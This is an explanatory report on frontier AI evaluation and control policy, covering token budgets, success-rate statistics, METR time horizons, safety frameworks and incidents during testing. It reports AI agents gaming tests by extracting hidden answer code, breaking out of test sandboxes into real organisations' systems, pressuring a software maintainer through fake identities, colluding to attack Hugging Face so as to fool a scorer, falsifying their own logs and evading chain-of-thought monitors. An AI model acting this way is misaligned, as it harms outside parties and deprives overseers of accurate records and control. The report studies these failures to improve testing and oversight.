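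Anthropic has since offered more access, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. In a separate project, Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks to study how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give about its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

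### Elicitation in practice

Elicitation depends largely on how much work the tester lets the model do. Testers measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones, and the April version of Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI studied the effect of such budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They used three simple methods: raising the token limit, letting the model replace earlier parts of a long session with a summary so that it could keep working, and allowing it to submit further answers after its first. The table gives the average gain from raising the token limit in four of their tests.

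| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

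The first two averages hide large differences between models. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate what the latest models can do. A larger budget did not help on HealthBench, where the models had stopped improving by the usual limit.

Feedback can affect scores as much as budget does. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers raised their scores by 25.2 points when testers told them whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Whether testers should give feedback depends on the use that the test represents. A hacker usually finds out whether a stolen password works, but someone asking a chatbot an obscure scientific question may be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

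A tight token limit can still be useful. UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it compares models over time on its short exercises. It acknowledges that this understates the models' ability, but without the limit recent models succeed so often that it cannot calculate the length of task at which they begin to fail. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets. High budgets are relevant to well-funded attackers, and low budgets to people who can afford only a few dollars' worth of computing.

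### How many runs

A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat the task to estimate the model's success rate. Ten attempts give only a very rough estimate.

One way to express the uncertainty is a Wilson interval, a range of success rates compatible with the result. For a success rate *p* observed over *n* attempts, the 95% interval is:

> [*p* + z²/2n ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

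For 3 successes in 10, the formula gives (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it gives about 31% to 83%. The two ranges overlap heavily. The formula also gives a sensible interval for 0 successes in 10, from 0% to about 28%, whereas the simplest textbook formula gives an interval of zero width.

A Fisher exact test compares the two versions directly, assuming that both are equally good. Between them they had 9 successes in 20 attempts, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 of the 20 succeed. In 62,120 of those, the two versions differ by at least as much as observed. The probability of such a gap by chance is therefore about 0.37, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes in 10, against the earlier version's 3 in 10, to get below that cut-off, since 8 gives a probability of 0.07.

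Ten attempts each are too few to tell whether the two versions are equally good, and the newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is some further evidence that it is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 42 attempts per model by the standard approximation, or nearly 50 for a Fisher test. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 42 attempts could use 4.2 billion tokens for each model.

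The number of trials an evaluation needs depends on the question. One genuine success is enough to show that a model *can* complete an attack. Showing that one model is better than another, or that a new safeguard has halved the success rate, takes many more trials.

Partial progress gives some extra information. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. But ten attempts at 32 steps are not 320 independent trials, because a model that gets stuck at step 10 may never reach the later steps.

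Rules meant to exclude lucky successes can also hide a real ability. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each set of conditions and counted a model as capable of a task only if it succeeded at least twice. This rule is sensible for comparing generations of models, but a model with a true success rate of 20% would meet it only about a quarter of the time, and that rate might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

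### Scoring, and METR's time horizon

Evaluators can score The Last Ones in two simple ways, by the share of attempts that finish and by the average number of steps completed. Other designs rate the operation as a whole. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, describes one such method in *Introducing SOLVE+*. Simple scores are easier for others to check, while more elaborate ones can give credit for the difficulty of an attack but depend more on their designers' judgement.

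METR's time horizon combines results from many tasks. METR measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *b* is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has a one-half chance of success. If a model has a horizon of 10 hours and *b* is 1, it should succeed at 91% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks. The horizon refers to human working time, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

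METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

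| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This makes sense if the question is whether the model will do the work as instructed, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success may overestimate the model, since finding a hole in a test is a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. With so little data left, the estimate's upper limit was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

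According to The Decoder, the suite also had only five tasks out of 228 that were designed to take 16 hours or more. A few changed results could therefore shift the curve a long way.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other test scores that OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than one based on METR's own measurements.

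METR added much longer tasks in its November update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### Reviewing the transcripts

A transcript is the record of what a model wrote and did during an attempt. Without it, a tester cannot tell whether the model succeeded by solving the task or by cheating, or whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because a tool was broken. The tester also needs to check it for refusals, remarks about being tested, and actions outside the permitted scope.

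There are usually too many transcripts for people to read. Anthropic had to search 141,006 of them in July 2026, which would have taken one person about six working years at five minutes each. Automated scanning makes this feasible, but it may miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for. When UK AISI investigated an incident of its own that month, it used software to scan the transcripts and had experts analyse them by hand.

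Reading transcripts after the test can correct a score, but it comes too late to stop a model from doing damage during the test.

### Checking that the environment is sealed

Cyber tests encourage a model to attack, so testers have to make sure it can reach only simulated targets. In 2026 several testers failed to do so. After OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching for similar incidents in its own evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

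The three incidents involved six attempts, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they went unnoticed for about three months.

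Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this to internet access that was "unintentionally made available" in a few cases. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* describes complaints from security experts that the company's account left key questions unanswered. The account did not give a total number of incidents, so outsiders cannot work out how common the problem was.

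UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately allowed internet access. In late July it ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

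The set-up was partly to blame, because some of the instructions were wrong and led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left messages and materials online that later agents found and used. This dependence would undermine calculations like those for The Last Ones.

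Evaluators have good reasons to allow internet access in a cyber test, because real attackers have it and an agent may need to download tools. UK AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. An isolated environment is safer but may understate what a model can do. A compromise is to allow only the connections the task requires.

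UK AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that a task can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers. It also concluded that clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have helped.

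A direct check is still necessary. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the environment was connected to the internet, and testing every possible route beforehand could have revealed the connection.

### What a test cannot show

**A failed test does not prove that a model lacks an ability.** UK AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, and a newer version completed it the following month. Even the same version might do better with more tokens or better tools. A careful report of a failure therefore states how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

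**A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.** During the test, it might follow rules more carefully because it expects an observer, or hold back an ability. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason extensively about its test environment, but found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch this, it would probably catch worse tendencies. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since it might only have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

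The Anthropic incidents show the opposite mistake, in which a model takes the real world for a test. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its planned action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real system and continued anyway, while a newer internal model stopped once it recognised this. Anthropic thinks this might mean that newer models behave better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. UK AISI does not know to what extent the agents in its own incident believed their surroundings were fictional.

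Tests of what models *tend* to do are especially open to criticism. In 2025 UK AISI criticised many studies of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's wishes, for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* includes a reply from Aengus Lynch, lead author on an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail. He said he had set out to create a shocking demonstration to educate people about the risks. That is a fair defence if the study is meant to prove that such behaviour is possible, but the study does not help estimate how often models would do this in ordinary use. That would require realistic situations and a comparison group.

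**Results may not carry over to work outside the task set.** In November 2026 Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's time-horizon chart greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can handle in real research. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than in a benchmark and AI completes much shorter tasks. This seriously challenges the use of time horizons to forecast what AI will do at work. However, staff at these companies choose which tasks to give to an AI, so the data reflect their habits as well as the models' abilities.

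Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* reports a similar argument about hacking from some sceptics, who point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not cause a catastrophe. But harm also depends on how many people attempt attacks and how well their targets defend themselves, which capability tests don't measure.

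Evaluators accept much of this criticism. UK AISI describes time horizons as inexact predictors of performance and limits its claims to tasks similar to those in its suite. METR is trying to narrow the gap with new open-ended tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by MIT Technology Review, welcomed the tasks but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

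## Reporting results and tying them to decisions

A test score has no consequences until someone decides what should follow from it. AI companies do this in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards and release decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly complete example. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement.

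Each kind has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

### From a score to a decision

OpenAI gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a given capability level. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has reached that level, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. If the model has reached it, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well those measures work and how much risk remains.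 The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The scores inform the finding but don't determine it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report published with the company's newest flagship model, gives results for four tests of whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The thresholds come from experts' scores. Because Astra refused many questions, OpenAI also calculated what the model would have scored if every refusal counted as correct.

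| Test | Threshold | Score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on ("tacit") knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of the four thresholds before the adjustment and three after it. OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High, and noted that laboratory trials might change this conclusion. This is sensible if a missed danger would do more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. The choice of tests is easier to dispute, because OpenAI assumes that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, an assumption that Jia and colleagues at SecureBio criticised.

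### The Astra decision

Under the framework, a model is Critical in cyber if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this view the night before, after a few days of testing. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It made the formal finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later.

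The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's security experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, asked it to break into them, and supervised without offering any ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra took no more than 12 hours to find a way to take over the operating system.

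Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but this is weaker evidence because the model may have learned about those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days.

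Some evidence supports a lower rating. Irregular, the outside testing company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The first condition also refers to *many* hardened systems, and the card describes expert tests on only two. OpenAI's and Irregular's results may differ because OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subordinate agents, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. OpenAI could have defended a finding of High on this evidence, but it chose the more cautious label.

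The label did not prevent a release because, under the framework, release depends on whether the safeguards are good enough for the model's abilities. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse more. The model on its own resisted 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop an agent in the middle of a task. OpenAI warned that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

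The card also contains a finding that weakens the case for release. The monitoring relies partly on reading Astra's chain of thought, and Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI replies that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. Both points may be true, but the second is reassuring only if Astra behaves in real use as it does in tests.

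Outsiders can check only parts of this chain. The wording of the Critical threshold had been public since April 2025, so they can see that OpenAI did not change it to fit Astra. The makers of the browser and operating system can confirm the flaws reported to them, but others do not know which products Astra broke into. OpenAI published only a summary of its Safeguards Report, leaving out details that might help attackers. The card attributes the final decision to "OpenAI leadership" without naming anyone.

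### Claude Opus 5.5 and the wording of CB-2

Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The meaning of "not CB-2" has changed. CB-2 used to describe a model that could significantly help people trying to make a novel weapon. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that under version 3.3 of the policy it describes only a model that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning that of world-leading specialists. He objects that this treats a lack of such specialists as the only obstacle that counts. He also notes that Anthropic calls the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in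 the model's system card.

Mowshowitz is right that the new threshold is harder to reach, since a model could greatly help a competent team without replacing a leading virologist. Anthropic might answer that the old wording was too vague to test, because "significantly" could mean almost anything. But unless the company has since widened the definition again, its finding on Opus 5.5 is less reassuring than the same finding under the old wording.

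Anthropic often assesses a new model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Claude Fable 5 in the same way. This saves a lot of testing, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the later ones.

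Outsiders can compare successive versions of the policy, as Mowshowitz did. They have less evidence about the finding itself, which METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 did not cover.

Anthropic can also apply different safeguards to the same model. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two forms of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A threshold finding can therefore determine whether anyone gets the model and, as with Astra, who gets which abilities.

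### What a usable report contains

STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, sets out what a company should disclose about its tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. The company should report which threat each test relates to, how the testers built and scored it, how hard they tried to elicit the capability, how the model and human experts performed, and how the results led to the conclusion.

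The biology part of the Astra card does well on most of these points. It reports that the virology test had 322 questions, which virologists wrote and reviewed, and that the human baseline came from 36 experts. It also describes a fault in a test that OpenAI is retiring. The model was supposed to pick out the working proteins from five candidates without knowing how many worked, but some versions inferred that only one did from a label containing "single_true".

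The card is weaker on elicitation. OpenAI writes that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods", but the text on the four novice tests does not give the number of attempts or the token budget, both of which can change a score considerably.

An exact score can be hard to interpret without the threshold it was compared with. Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs (78.05%) from OpenAI's research. OpenAI reports that this is below its threshold for High in AI self-improvement, but the text does not give the threshold, so Astra could have fallen short by anywhere from one to nine bugs.

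AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, covers outside testers' independence, their access to the model, and what they can disclose. The Astra card specifies which versions SecureBio tested and that OpenAI had switched off its classifiers for the capability tests. Its passage on Irregular gives detailed scores but omits how long the testers had, who paid them, and whether they could publish on their own. METR's reports come closer to what a reader needs because they describe METR's access and the developer's control over the text.

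### One result, written twice

Few officials have time to read a system card. They usually need to know what they have to decide, what the evidence implies for that decision, and how likely it is to be wrong. Irregular's result on Astra can serve as an example. A technical report might put it like this:

Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 (38%; 95% Wilson interval 32% to 45%) and Sol solved 34 (15%; 11% to 20%). Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The tests ran without public internet access. The intervals are valid only if the challenges are a random sample of such tasks, which they may not be.

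A two-page brief for a minister might begin:

> We recommend that you ask hospitals, banks and power companies to install security updates faster, before this AI model becomes widely available. The model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while its predecessor solved 34. An outside tester found that it could not break into fully protected systems, but the developer's own experts say it broke into a well-protected browser, so good protection helps but does not guarantee safety. We are confident that the model is better at hacking than its predecessor, but we do not know how well it would do against a live network with people defending it. The developer plans to limit these abilities to vetted users, and we have not tested how well that works.

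The brief combines real findings with an invented recommendation. The rest of the two pages would set out the alternatives, what each would cost, who disagrees, and when the advice is likely to go out of date. The brief leaves out the confidence intervals because they would not change the decision. It keeps the disagreement between the two sets of experts because an official who heard only about Irregular's tests might conclude that protected systems were safe.

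### Do evaluations change decisions?

The best evidence that a result influenced a decision is that the result is dated before the decision and the person who made the decision attributes it to the result. Even then, the decision might have been the same without the result.

Astra comes closest. OpenAI announced a test result and, in the same post, paused some internal work because of it. But OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, which *Path to Astra* links to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early findings on Astra as reasons for the company's work on stronger safeguards. The break-in may have changed OpenAI's behaviour as much as the evaluations did.

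UK AISI published its quick findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after the announcement, when Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model from general release. The findings are therefore weak evidence that the institute influenced the release, though Anthropic might have received private results earlier. The thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy do not explain the decision either. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview.

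Repairs are a more modest and probably more common kind of influence. Some follow reports from UK AISI's red team. OpenAI's own testers also found new ways to get Astra to help with attacks, and the company added countermeasures. When it retried older tricks, the ones already reported did not produce working attacks on ExploitBench. These accounts are plausible, but they come from the organisations involved. They would be more convincing if an outside tester repeated its attack after the repair and published both results.

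There is less evidence that government tests have led to restrictions on a release. On 7 August OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on testing Astra, but *Path to Astra* does not attribute any of the later restrictions to a government's findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that American vetting of AI models has little influence on outcomes. If a model is released with restrictions after a government has tested it, the restrictions may have other causes.

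### Companies can rewrite their own thresholds

A company that sets its own thresholds can also move them. Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Its rewritten framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI could do this only if it announced the change, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) found safety experts split over the changes.

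In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument, particularly for a company that believes it is more careful than its rivals. But every company can make it, and if they all do, their promises won't slow any of them down.

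OpenAI's treatment of Astra raised a similar problem. For a model that is Critical in cyber, the April 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached it, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some work on Astra had continued. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet formally found Astra to be Critical, and that the controls it introduced in August were the safeguards the framework called for. But OpenAI had published no Critical standard for outsiders to compare those controls with.

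Companies do need to revise these policies, because tests become too easy and threat models turn out to be wrong. They can make revisions easier to trust by judging the next model under both the old rule and the new one. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it replaced two of its biology tests and reported Astra's scores on the old ones a final time. Anthropic could do the same for CB-2.

The frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices align with requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

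### The dispute over CAISI's results

Public testing bodies could give outsiders something to compare with the companies' accounts, but only if they can publish. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the order. Until then CAISI had published evaluations, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. NIST still listed that evaluation on its website in early June.

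The order came shortly after a 2 June executive order that gave much of the work to other agencies. The executive order required the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring advanced models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. According to Gizmodo, some officials believed the executive order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

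Keeping some results secret can be reasonable. For example, a detailed account of how a model broke into a bank's software could help criminals before the bank repairs it. This does not justify withholding everything, since a testing body can publish a score and describe its method without describing the attack, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued for publication in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He wrote that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the NSA's involvement and asked that CAISI be allowed to continue its work alongside the agency, publishing where possible.

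In an August letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that CAISI was still not publishing its results, particularly on how Chinese models manipulate content (Khanna 2026). He also cited a July evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by CAISI and UK AISI, so at least some findings were still reaching people outside the administration. According to the Associated Press, the center was still not publishing its research in early November.

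## Policy for keeping AI systems under control

Engineers who work on AI control build the restrictions and monitoring meant to stop an AI system from causing serious harm. People who work on policy decide which developers must have them, what evidence would show that they work, and who can check it. Export controls, despite the similar name, are a different subject. They limit who can buy advanced chips and other technology, but they don't stop a company's own agents from breaking into other people's computers.

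Many of the rules cover what happens inside a company before it releases a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much of today's control policy responds to that incident.

### The Hugging Face investigation

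On 8 July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that received one often looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. From 11 July about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

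Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated as outsiders on OpenAI's premises. They set out their findings and terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark's design contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question.

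The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site and began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set. In total, they spent six days there, interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, and worked from about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought and over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. METR reports that each return visit led to significant revisions, so a right to return and request more data is worth including in any agreement of this kind.

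The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions and succeeded in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small experiment.

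The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, and they had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure. The agreement also left out a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its planned repairs, whether the incident was part of a pattern, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could therefore establish a good deal about what the agents did, but little about whether it would happen again. METR has proposed fuller investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess the planned countermeasures. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months.

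METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR could say whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions, and said they did not, except where the report noted them. It also admits that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

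Another weakness, unrelated to OpenAI's terms, was the investigators' heavy reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the incident. They used it to analyse the text because there was far too much to read themselves. METR did not notice the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

### What followed

OpenAI changed its own rules first. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then allowed such work again in a more limited form, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, an agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. By November, its stated approach was to train frontier models without live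 internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported incidents are not 80 confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

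The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000. Bonta is also asking for a court order to change how OpenAI works, which could matter far more. If he gets one, someone with technical knowledge will have to write its terms.

### Drafting rules for internal use

A company cannot review every use of a model, so someone has to decide which uses need approval. OpenAI divides development into three stages: research in sandboxes (isolated test environments), practical work by employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. For Astra, OpenAI also introduced a compulsory alignment test before wider use inside the company. Stages are easy to administer, but the Hugging Face attack came from agents at the research stage. The alternative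 is to require approval at any stage whenever a model can run code or reach a network. That would have covered ExploitGym, but it would also require many more reviews. If serious incidents keep coming from uses that didn't need approval, the rule exempts the wrong uses.

Drafters of rules on logging and monitoring have to weigh broader coverage against the extra computing power it requires. In August OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Help Net Security, this adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. Drafters also have to decide who can alter the records, since the agents in July tried to falsify theirs. OpenAI has recommended keeping records in storage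 that nobody can overwrite.

A logging rule is failing if agents take actions that leave no record. To check for this, METR's investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They estimated that their transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. A regulator could require a similar spot check every month.

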